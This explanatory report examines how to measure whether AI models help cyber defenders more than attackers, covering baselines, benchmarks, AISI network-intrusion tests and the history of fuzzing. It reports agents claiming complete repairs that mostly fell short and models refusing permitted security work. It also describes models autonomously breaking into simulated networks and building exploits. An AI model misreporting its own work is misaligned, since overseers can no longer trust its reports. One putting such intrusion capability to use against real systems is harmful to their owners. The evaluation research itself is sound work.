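# Measuring How Much AI Helps Defenders as Well as Attackers

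## What does it mean to measure defensive uplift?

Defensive uplift is how much an AI model improves people's ability to prevent, detect, limit or repair harm, and offensive uplift is how much it improves people's ability to cause harm. Many of the skills are dual-use, meaning that they serve both purposes. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can find it for the bank or for a thief. Researchers, AI companies and governments have spent several years measuring offensive uplift. Far less work exists on defensive uplift, and less still on net assessment, which means estimating both kinds of uplift for the same threat and reporting what they imply together.

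The established tests are called dangerous-capability assessments. A developer or an outside tester checks, usually before release, whether a model can do something that would make a severe harm much easier, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies run these tests under safety frameworks that they write and publish themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has enough protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help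 novices build biological weapons.

Each assessment needs a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, with what skill and money, through which steps, and against what obstacles. For example, a threat model might begin with a gang that has little technical skill and wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The same AI might greatly increase what that gang can do but add almost nothing to an intelligence service that already employs experts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often skip this part. Most companies judge risk by capability thresholds, which treat what a model can do as a stand-in for how likely and how severe a harm is, and so neglect outside factors such as who is currently attacking whom. Assessments of defense need a threat model just as much, because a tool that suits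 a bank's twenty security analysts may be useless to a hospital with one overworked administrator.

### Uplift is a difference, so the baseline matters

Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with the model and without it. The cleanest design is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns access to the model at random so that the two groups differ on average only in that access. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 analysts each classify the same 20 suspicious emails. If those with the model classify 15 correctly on average and those without it classify 11 correctly, the estimated uplift is 4 emails out of 20, though the small size of the trial makes that estimate uncertain.

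People in the field define "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has tied uplift studies to what bad actors could do. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement, while access to AI can also leave people no better off or make them perform worse. Defenders, for example, may lose time checking a model's mistakes, so their uplift can be zero or negative. The guidelines' template for a sound claim names the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change,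 the human outcome, the period, and the counterfactual, meaning the situation without that access.

The counterfactual, or baseline, is the item on that list that most easily changes the answer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, describes several baselines in use, including no AI at all, the company's own previous model, and rival companies' models.

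A no-AI baseline is hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that researchers commonly let the control group use the internet, sometimes only "2023 level online resources". But search engines now have AI built in, and participants can go home and ask a commercial chatbot. Either one improves the control group's results, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

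When the baseline is an older model, the measured uplift depends heavily on how hard the test is. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular gave two OpenAI models the same hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the simulated network attacks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94%. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the same two models in Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Irregular's network challenges could show almost no improvement because the older model already solved nearly all of them.

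The remaining baseline is a model that anyone can already get, such as an open-weight model, which users can download and run without supervision. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A company can therefore argue that its new model adds little danger to what is already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against basing a release decision on that comparison alone, because each model can look like a small addition to the last while the total risk keeps growing. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

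Most of this argument concerns attackers, but the choice of baseline can also distort a comparison between attackers and defenders. A company that measured offensive uplift against a free open model, and defensive uplift against no AI at all, would find little danger and great benefit in the same product. A fair comparison uses one baseline for both, or gives a reason for using two. Using two can be justified, for example, because a criminal can run any model he can download, whereas a hospital's rules may forbid its staff from doing so.

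### The life of a software flaw

Much of the evidence on defensive uplift comes from cybersecurity, and much of that concerns vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. A vulnerability that defenders deal with properly goes through five stages. First, someone finds it. Second, the finder reports it to the software's maker or, if the program is open-source, to a maintainer, who looks after the program and decides which reports and changes to accept. Third, the maker or maintainer confirms that the flaw is real, since many reports are false positives, meaning they describe something harmless or a bug that no attacker could use. Fourth, someone writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and the maker publishes it, often along with an entry in the public international catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities (a CVE). Fifth, every organization that runs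 the software has to install the patch, and its machines stay open to attack until it does.

An attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to attack a system. A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers have an exploit before the maker knows about it, or if they are already exploiting it when it becomes public. Even after the maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what the maker repaired, and attack systems that have not been updated.

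| Stage | What a defender could do with an AI model | What an attacker could do with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Search its own code for flaws before release | Search the same code and keep the flaw secret |
| Reported | Write a clear report with steps to reproduce the flaw | Build an exploit while the report waits for a reader |
| Confirmed | Reproduce the flaw and discard false positives | Check that the exploit works reliably |
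| Patched | Write a patch and test that nothing else breaks | Compare old and new code to locate the flaw |
| Installed | Find machines that lack the patch and update them | Find the same machines and break in |

In several rows, attackers and defenders do nearly identical technical work. For instance, a working exploit is also the best proof a maintainer can have that a report is genuine. But the defender has to reach the last row on every machine, while an attacker can stop after one success.

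That difference recurs throughout the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna. They argue that AI readily cuts the steps and time needed to find vulnerabilities, write exploits and deceive people. Checking alerts and installing patches are harder to speed up, because several teams have to coordinate and a careless change can break a working system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders need ten days to find a flaw, five to confirm it, ten to write a patch and sixty to install it everywhere. A model that cuts the search to one day does that task ten times faster but shortens the defenders' whole process only from 85 days to 76.

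### Three meanings of defensive uplift

The arithmetic shows why "AI helps defenders" can be true in one sense and nearly empty in another. The phrase covers three different quantities.

One measure is a model's score on a defensive task, such as the share of known flaws in a test set that it repairs correctly. Scores are inexpensive to produce, easy to repeat, and require no human defenders. Strictly speaking, a score measures capability rather than uplift, though companies and journalists often present it as uplift.

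Another measure is how much better human defenders do with the model than without it, which is uplift in the proper sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that a strong benchmark result does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks. Analysts may distrust good advice or accept bad advice. The distinction between score and uplift is less clear when an AI agent does the whole job alone, because its score on a realistic system is then close to the benefit its owner would get, but somebody usually still has to approve the patch.

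Most people care about a fall in real harm, such as fewer break-ins, less stolen money and fewer infections, but here too it is uncertain whether gains on narrower measures carry over. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a model's attack capabilities alone cannot show how much risk it poses, because practical constraints limit what attackers do with them and some capabilities lead to far more damage than others. The same argument applies to defense. Analysts who clear alerts twice as fast may not reduce the number of successful attacks if the alerts that matter sit unread for some other reason or if attackers move on to a weaker target. Break-ins can also rise in a year when AI helped defenders a great deal, because it helped attackers too. The right comparison is with the number of break-ins defenders would otherwise have suffered, but nobody can rerun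 the year without AI to see what would have happened.

### What current models can do, and why most tests stop at attack

As of December 2026, the strongest models can break into a well-protected simulated company network with no human help. The clearest evidence is the AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy, published on December 1. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but it left none in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute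 had not seen before in its simulated networks. In April of the same year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was reported to be the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Some of the conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two results may differ because of the extra access or because the targets were different. Still, the institute regards its result as a lower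 bound on these models' abilities, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security operations center, the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. The test therefore cannot show whether such a team, with or without its own AI, would have caught the intruder. The skill it measured is also dual-use, since the owner of a similar network could order the same run for a few hundred dollars to find the ways in. The institute did not set out to measure whether the owner's staff could then close them, which is a question about defensive uplift.

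That is typical, partly because of how developers write their thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. To decide whether its model has crossed such a threshold, a company would need to test only the model's ability to attack. A few frameworks mention weighing benefits, though Ziosi and colleagues describe those references as limited.

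Attack is also easier to score. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that the British institute and its American counterpart used to test the Chinese model. Testers give the model a vulnerability and count how often it produces a complete exploit, which either works or doesn't. A defender's success is often an attack that never happens, which is much harder to count. The National Academies consultation cites the early internet as a precedent, because engineers could easily demonstrate new capabilities, while security was hard to quantify and often came second.

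The National Academies document extends the complaint to both sides. It states that there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change. The National Academies intended the document to inform decisions and excluded formal findings from it, so this is the judgment of three specialists, not the result of a systematic survey. It is consistent with the varied definitions and baselines described above. The statement of task already assumed a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" and asked what could track changes in the advantage of attackers or defenders.

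For now, expert opinion fills much of the gap. Experts in the consultation expected AI to favor attackers in the near term, but thought it could later favor defenders if organizations invest in continuous, automated defense of their systems, which they know better than outsiders do. In an expert survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten respondents thought AI would very likely improve every defensive capability listed, from finding vulnerabilities to responding to incidents, while 57% said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. These views are consistent because the first concerns only defenders and the second compares them with attackers.

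## Why is defense harder to score than attack, and can one score stand for both?

Most hacking tests end with a result that a tester can check quickly. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the standard format, the tester hides a secret string (the flag) inside a practice system, and a model that returns the string has broken in. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call attack success "self-certifying" for this reason. Defensive success has no such proof. Their example is a file server with a flaw that lets outsiders read private files. An attacker needs to find only one piece of the program that mishandles a file name. The defender has to find and correct every such piece without switching off downloads, which are the server's purpose.

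A tester therefore has more to check when scoring a defense than when scoring an attack. The defense must remove the threat without breaking the system, most of its alarms must be real, and all of this must still hold after an opponent notices the change and tries something else.

Checking that a program still works takes much of the labor. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real flaws in open-source programs. It had about 1,200 candidates before the search for tests of normal function. That search cut the candidates to about 800, mainly because the AI agent preparing the tests could not find any or get them to run. Human experts then rejected about a quarter of those left.

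Defense is even harder to score when the attacker adapts, because a repair that stops one exploit may fail against another, while an exploit only has to work once to count. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, let AI attackers and AI defenders take turns on the same software. They looked at 524 stretches of testing in which a defender's work had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them (about 18%) another exploit still succeeded. That count includes half-finished repairs, but it is more useful than the result of a separate analysis, in which attackers won 115 of 117 rounds after reading the defender's code change. Those wins include cases where the repair broke the program, many of the rounds continued the same sessions and so were not independent, and the researchers checked only five rounds in detail.

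### False alarms and the base rate

Testers can check a repair by running the code, but much of a defender's work is watching for attacks, which is harder to score. Detection is measured by recall, the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. The difficulty is that precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines.

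Suppose an organization's systems record 100,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Although both rates look excellent, the detector would flag about 1,000 harmless events a day and only about 10 malicious ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

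About 99% of alarms are false. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take 168 hours, or a full shift for 21 people. Raising recall to 100% hardly helps, because the detector was missing only one event every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, leaves about 10 false alarms a day and raises precision to roughly 50%.

Now suppose a researcher tests the same detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless events, a convenient mix for a benchmark. It raises 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 99%, although the detector itself hasn't changed. A defensive score from a balanced test set can therefore be a poor predictor of performance for a working security team unless the tester also reports the false-alarm rate and the base rate the team will face.

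Attack tests mostly leave out the corresponding penalty for errors. The AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The seven failed attempts therefore used up only computing time. In a defended network, any one of them might have exposed the intruder, if an analyst had noticed the alert among many others.

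### Reading one score as evidence for both sides

Finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a developer could present the same high score as a warning about criminals and as good news for hospitals. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a serious argument for treating attack skill as defensive. It notes that security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and argues that tools that only search for vulnerabilities struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. On this view, AI agents need to be able to hack to keep up with other agents that can.

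The argument is right about discovery, but what happens after discovery is a separate matter. The main task in *CyberGym* (2025) falls almost midway between attack and defense. For each of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, an agent receives the program's code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A maintainer can use that input to confirm a bug report, and an attacker can use it to start building an exploit.

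The best agents scored about 20% in 2025. Scores have since risen so much that *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, a company that sells AI security tools, describes a noisy practical ceiling where the difference between 90% and 95% may mean very little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in June 2026 that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated.

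Even if a model scores 90% at finding flaws, software is no safer until people confirm the flaws, write patches and install them. To use the model at all, maintainers must be able to afford it and have their employer's permission, and the model must not refuse the work. If a maintainer can handle only 20 reports a month, a model that finds 200 flaws a month instead of 20 won't lead to more repairs.

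An attacker must meet different conditions. The attacker also needs access to a model that won't refuse or to an open-weight one. The flaw must allow something worse than a crash. The victim must still be running the vulnerable version somewhere the attacker can reach, and the attacker has to get something valuable out before anybody intervenes.

Researchers have measured the step from crash to control fairly well. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and split exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line, through crashing the program, to running any code the attacker chooses. The agents received the patch, so they knew where the flaw was. Publicly available models routinely triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 reached the last step, on a single flaw and with its maker's own software tools.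 Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached it on 18 of the 41. A tester who counted only crashes would have seen far less difference between Mythos Preview and the public models.

Newer models have scored higher. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 78% on ExploitBench and describes the figure as the share of targets captured. But Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard's mean-capability score is the average share of the 16 steps completed. If the 78% is that average, it doesn't mean the model gained full control on 78% of the flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, with a similar lead on *ExploitGym*, a larger test of whether agents can turn known flaws into attacks. On that test, Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 157 of 898 cases and GPT-5.5 for 120.

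These numbers don't measure whether the same model could repair what it broke. In June 2026, Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on tasks that require changing real code to fix vulnerabilities without damaging the program. The model scored 59.8% on functionality and only 19.0% on security, despite its strong results on offensive benchmarks. Endor Labs sells security products and this is one benchmark, so the 19% shouldn't carry much weight alone. But a single hacking score would hide this kind of gap between attack and defense.

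A bug-finding score is good evidence about a step that attackers and defenders share, but weak evidence about which side gains more. Researchers have to test both sides on the same flaws to learn that.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) was an early attempt to score both attack and defense. The models it tested are now old, but its design is still instructive. It used 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. Every agent was given three kinds of task. In Detect, the agent had to find a flaw that nobody had pointed out to it and prove it with an exploit. In Exploit, it was given the details of a particular flaw and had to attack it. In Patch, it was given the same kind of details and had to repair the code. A patch succeeded if the researchers' exploit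 stopped working and the system still passed its health checks. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

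Codex CLI and Claude Code are coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. For several reasons, the results don't show that AI favored defenders by a wide margin, although the rows for these two tools could be read that way.

The Patch task gives the agent a description of the flaw, so the agent skips the hardest part of defense, which is finding it. One flaw, in the Lunary platform, let a user delete a project belonging to another organization. An agent that knew this could fix it by adding one condition to one line of code. Without the description, it would have had to notice the missing condition somewhere in the whole program, and the best agent on the Detect task found 5 of 40 flaws. The Exploit task also provides a description, so comparing it with Patch is fair. But neither task resembles the position of a defender who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

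The tool mattered as much as the model. With o3-high, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws, while the researchers' own simpler agent patched 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools help more with repairing code than with attacking it because they have special functions for editing files. Refusals may have widened the gap between repair and attack scores. Codex CLI declined to act on safety grounds in 14.1% of cases with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, and agents presumably refuse requests for exploits more often than requests for fixes.

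The researchers also tried to express the results in dollars. Across all eight agents they tested, successful patches corresponded to $69,508 in bounties and successful detections to $9,700. They gave no dollar figure for Exploit because the harm from a working exploit is harder to price.

*CyberGym-E2E* shows how much agents benefit from information about a flaw. In one set of tasks, Shi and colleagues gave agents an input that triggered the flaw and a log of the resulting crash. In the other, agents got only the code and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 82.3% of the tasks with the extra information and 19.2% without it. The gap was much smaller for the newer GPT-5.4, which succeeded at 87.1% and 65.9%, though the researchers tested it on a larger set of flaws.

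In the 65.9% figure, Shi and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it found and fixed any flaw in the program. GPT-5.4 fixed the particular flaw on record in only 22.2% of cases. This generous scoring rule suits attack much better than defense, because an attacker can use any exploitable flaw, while a defender who fixes a different flaw from the one the attacker has found is still exposed to that attack. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, which automatic tools can detect from the resulting crash.

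*CWE-bench*, from November 2026, gives agents less help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted new flaws in real open-source programs and told agents what each system does and which attackers it should withstand, but not what was wrong, where, or how many places needed fixing. The 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 67% of tasks on a single attempt and 79% in at least one of four attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network in every run it completed, scored 64% and 73%.

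Counting the best of four attempts makes sense for attackers, because someone who tries four exploits can see which one worked. A defender with four candidate patches doesn't know which one is right, and the agents are poor judges of it. In the nonpublic tasks that Heldt and colleagues set, agents reported a complete repair in 12 runs with a known score, and 9 of those runs fell short of full marks. A defender might care more about how often all four attempts succeed, and on that measure GPT-6 Astra moves ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, with 138 tasks against 132.

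Heldt and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of attack and defense. They gave three AI systems the same crash information for 209 publicly known memory flaws and asked each system both to trigger the flaws and to repair them. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it triggered, 175 compared with 161, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

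GPT-5.3-Codex looks like the most defender-friendly of the three models only because it was much worse at attacking. It repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5. Subtracting one score from the other hides this, and a company that released a model weak at everything could report an excellent balance.

Whether attack or repair scored higher also depended on the software and the kind of flaw. Heldt and colleagues built five test environments around flaws with no published solution, and repair scored higher in two and attack in three. Repair also scored higher in two further environments built around weaknesses in encryption. Among 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 and repaired 11. The researchers chose software they knew well, so an average of these results would not show how attack and repair compare in software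 generally. "Attack" on the 209 known flaws also meant only reproducing the fault, which is well short of the full control that ExploitBench measures. Live contests between attackers and defenders remove some of these artificial limits.

### Attack and investigation at the same price

Defensive work includes investigating break-ins as well as repair. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared investigation with attack while holding the budget fixed, using the same kind of agent on both sides and changing only its tools.

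The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. The defense test came from Boss of the SOC, a 2017 contest that the security software maker Splunk wrote for the staff of security operations centers (SOCs). Agents searched the logs of a fictional company hit by a website defacement and a ransomware infection to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points, and lost points for using hints. In most runs the researchers stopped any attempt that spent more than $2.10, and ran every task three times.

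| Model | Cybench (attack) | Boss of the SOC (defense) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before account verification | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after account verification | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.5 was the best attacker among these models, beating Claude Opus 4.8 by a wide margin on Cybench, but Opus 4.8 did better at investigating the logs. Weak models tended to be weak at both tasks. GLM 4.7 Flash, for instance, scored 25.6% and 38.4%. A single score may therefore be enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but not to rank the strong ones for a particular job.

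Two of the rows measure refusal policy more than ability. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of them. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, while its defensive score fell. The researchers don't attribute either change to verification alone, because other things may have changed between the runs. Still, the same model's attack score can vary widely depending on who is using it.

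Kassianik and colleagues' main finding is that a larger budget raised attack scores more than defense scores. They replayed the finished runs with a limit of $0.80 and compared the results with the full runs. The larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points on attack and 2.6 on defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on attack and nothing on defense, and in fresh runs, doubling its budget to $4.20 added less than one point on defense. They conclude that extra computing gives an attacker more attempts, while an investigator who has missed the crucial log entry mostly uses it for more useless searches.

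This is plausible, and it would matter a lot if it held generally, because the side that gets more from extra spending would gain more as computing gets cheaper. But GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defense. Its attack score was already near the ceiling at $0.80, and so was Claude Opus 4.8's defensive score. Some of the difference in scaling may therefore reflect how much room each score had left to rise.

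Another weakness of the defensive scores is that the models had probably seen at least some of the answers in training, since the contest is public and years old. When the researchers gave the models only the questions, without the logs or any tools, GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% under the same conditions, so the contamination doesn't affect all models equally.

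The contest also leaves out the base-rate problem. The agent could assume in every question that an attack had taken place, and for 23 of the 31 questions it also received the answers to earlier ones. It never had to examine logs from an ordinary day and conclude that nothing had happened. Later benchmarks for incident response come closer to testing this.

### Breaches that don't begin with a software flaw

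Security practitioners' broader complaint is that almost everything above concerns vulnerabilities. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited in CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. The rest began with something else, such as a stolen password, a phishing message or a trusted supplier's access. If AI repairs prevented half of the breaches that begin with exploitation, and attackers didn't switch to another route, the total number of breaches would fall by about 15%.

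CrowdStrike sells the monitoring and investigation services that it says benchmarks neglect, and it holds the kind of customer data that it says good tests need. But the percentages come from Verizon, so the point doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's own claims. The point is limited, though, because exploitation is now the most common single way in, so vulnerability tests cover the largest category. The figures also describe only how attackers got in, and an intruder who arrives with a stolen password may still use a software flaw to reach the rest of the network.

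The omission affects both sides of the comparison, because a test like *BountyBench* doesn't measure how much AI helps an analyst spot a stolen account or a criminal write the message used to steal it. There is no reason to expect the two gaps to cancel out. A test of whether a model favors a hospital or the gang attacking it would also have to cover passwords and phishing, where success is harder to define for both attacker and defender.

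## Did earlier bug-finding tools help defenders more than attackers?

Long before language models, anyone could download programs that automatically search software for flaws. Fuzzers feed a program malformed inputs until it fails, and static analyzers inspect a program's code without running it. Like AI, these tools can be used by both attackers and defenders. Their record suggests they gave defenders an edge where somebody ran them continuously and fixed the flaws they found, and made much less difference elsewhere.

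### How the tools work

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) recount in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities* how a storm led to the start of fuzzing. One of them was working from home over a telephone line when rain added stray characters to the connection, and the characters crashed ordinary programs. The three then deliberately sent random characters to almost 90 utility programs on each of six versions of UNIX, and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. When Miller repeated the test with other colleagues in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited*, the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates.

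Modern fuzzers are less blind. AFL, which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, works in a loop:

1. It takes a valid input, such as a small image file, and changes it at random.
2. It runs the program on the changed input and records which branches of the code the program reaches.
3. If the input reached a new branch, AFL keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
4. If the program crashed, AFL saves the input for a person to examine.

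Repeating this thousands of times a second takes the fuzzer gradually deeper into the program. Google's syzkaller applies the same idea to operating system kernels, feeding them sequences of requests instead of files. Google runs it continuously on Linux and automatically emails the results to Linux developers. It has found thousands of bugs, though hundreds of its reports remain open.

A static analyzer builds a model of the paths a program could take and looks for errors, such as using memory after it has been released. It can examine rare paths that a fuzzer might never reach. But because it doesn't run the program, it can't show that a fault actually happens, so it raises more false alarms than a fuzzer does.

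*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), by Al Bessey and colleagues at Coverity, describes how customers responded to the company's static analyzer. Once more than about 30% of reports were false positives, people began to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Developers who didn't understand a report often marked it as false, even when it was right. Some customers disliked upgrades because a better version raised their count of open bugs. The tool's ability to find flaws was therefore only part of its value to defenders, who, unlike attackers, also had to persuade colleagues that the bugs were real.

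Public argument about the danger of such tools peaked in 1995 over SATAN, a free scanner by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema. It probed the machines on a network for known weaknesses rather than new ones and explained how to remove them. Critics said it would help intruders who lacked the skill to find those weaknesses themselves, while supporters replied that intruders already had such tools and administrators didn't. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, during the dispute.

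The wave of break-ins that critics feared did not follow SATAN's release, but administrators didn't rush to repair their networks either. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites and found potentially serious weaknesses in more than 60% of them. Nobody measured how many break-ins there would have been without SATAN, so we can't tell which side gained more. The episode does show that organizations can leave most of their weaknesses unrepaired even when a free tool lists them and explains how to fix them.

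### Continuous fuzzing at Google

Google tried to solve that problem for open-source software by doing much of the work itself. In 2016 it launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source programs and reports the crashes privately to maintainers. After a set period, normally 90 days, it makes the details public even if no one has fixed the bug.

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By August 2023, about 1,000 projects had used its reports to fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and some 36,000 bugs, according to the project's own description as copied by Ecosyste.ms. The most recent full count, from May 2025, was 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to a summary titled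 *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*.

These rounded totals work out to about 140 vulnerabilities a month between 2023 and 2025, up from an average of 125 a month before that, so discovery had not obviously slowed after years of fuzzing. The stock of flaws may be barely shrinking, or programmers may keep adding new ones while Google keeps testing more code.

Maintainers did fix these bugs, whereas they didn't reliably fix the ones Coverity reported. A crash comes with the input that causes it, so a maintainer can reproduce the fault instead of arguing about it. But we can't infer from the 13,000 repaired vulnerabilities how many attacks were prevented.

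### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

A defender who finds a flaw gains only if an attacker would have found it too, because a flaw that no attacker ever finds does no harm. Repairing it also has a cost, because the published patch points attackers to the flaw. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004, put both effects into one inequality. Disclosing a flaw along with its patch reduces the expected damage only if:

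p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_private is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and C_public is the damage after everyone knows. Disclosing the flaw makes C_public certain. If the finder keeps quiet, users suffer both kinds of damage with probability p. If the two kinds are equally bad, disclosure lowers the expected damage only when p is above 50%.

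Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often separate groups find the same flaw. One, the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected from 2002 to 2016. The researchers estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year, and 0.87% within 90 days. Over the 14 years, the figure was 40%. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. The researchers concluded that attackers may have the advantage, because defenders were mostly finding other flaws.

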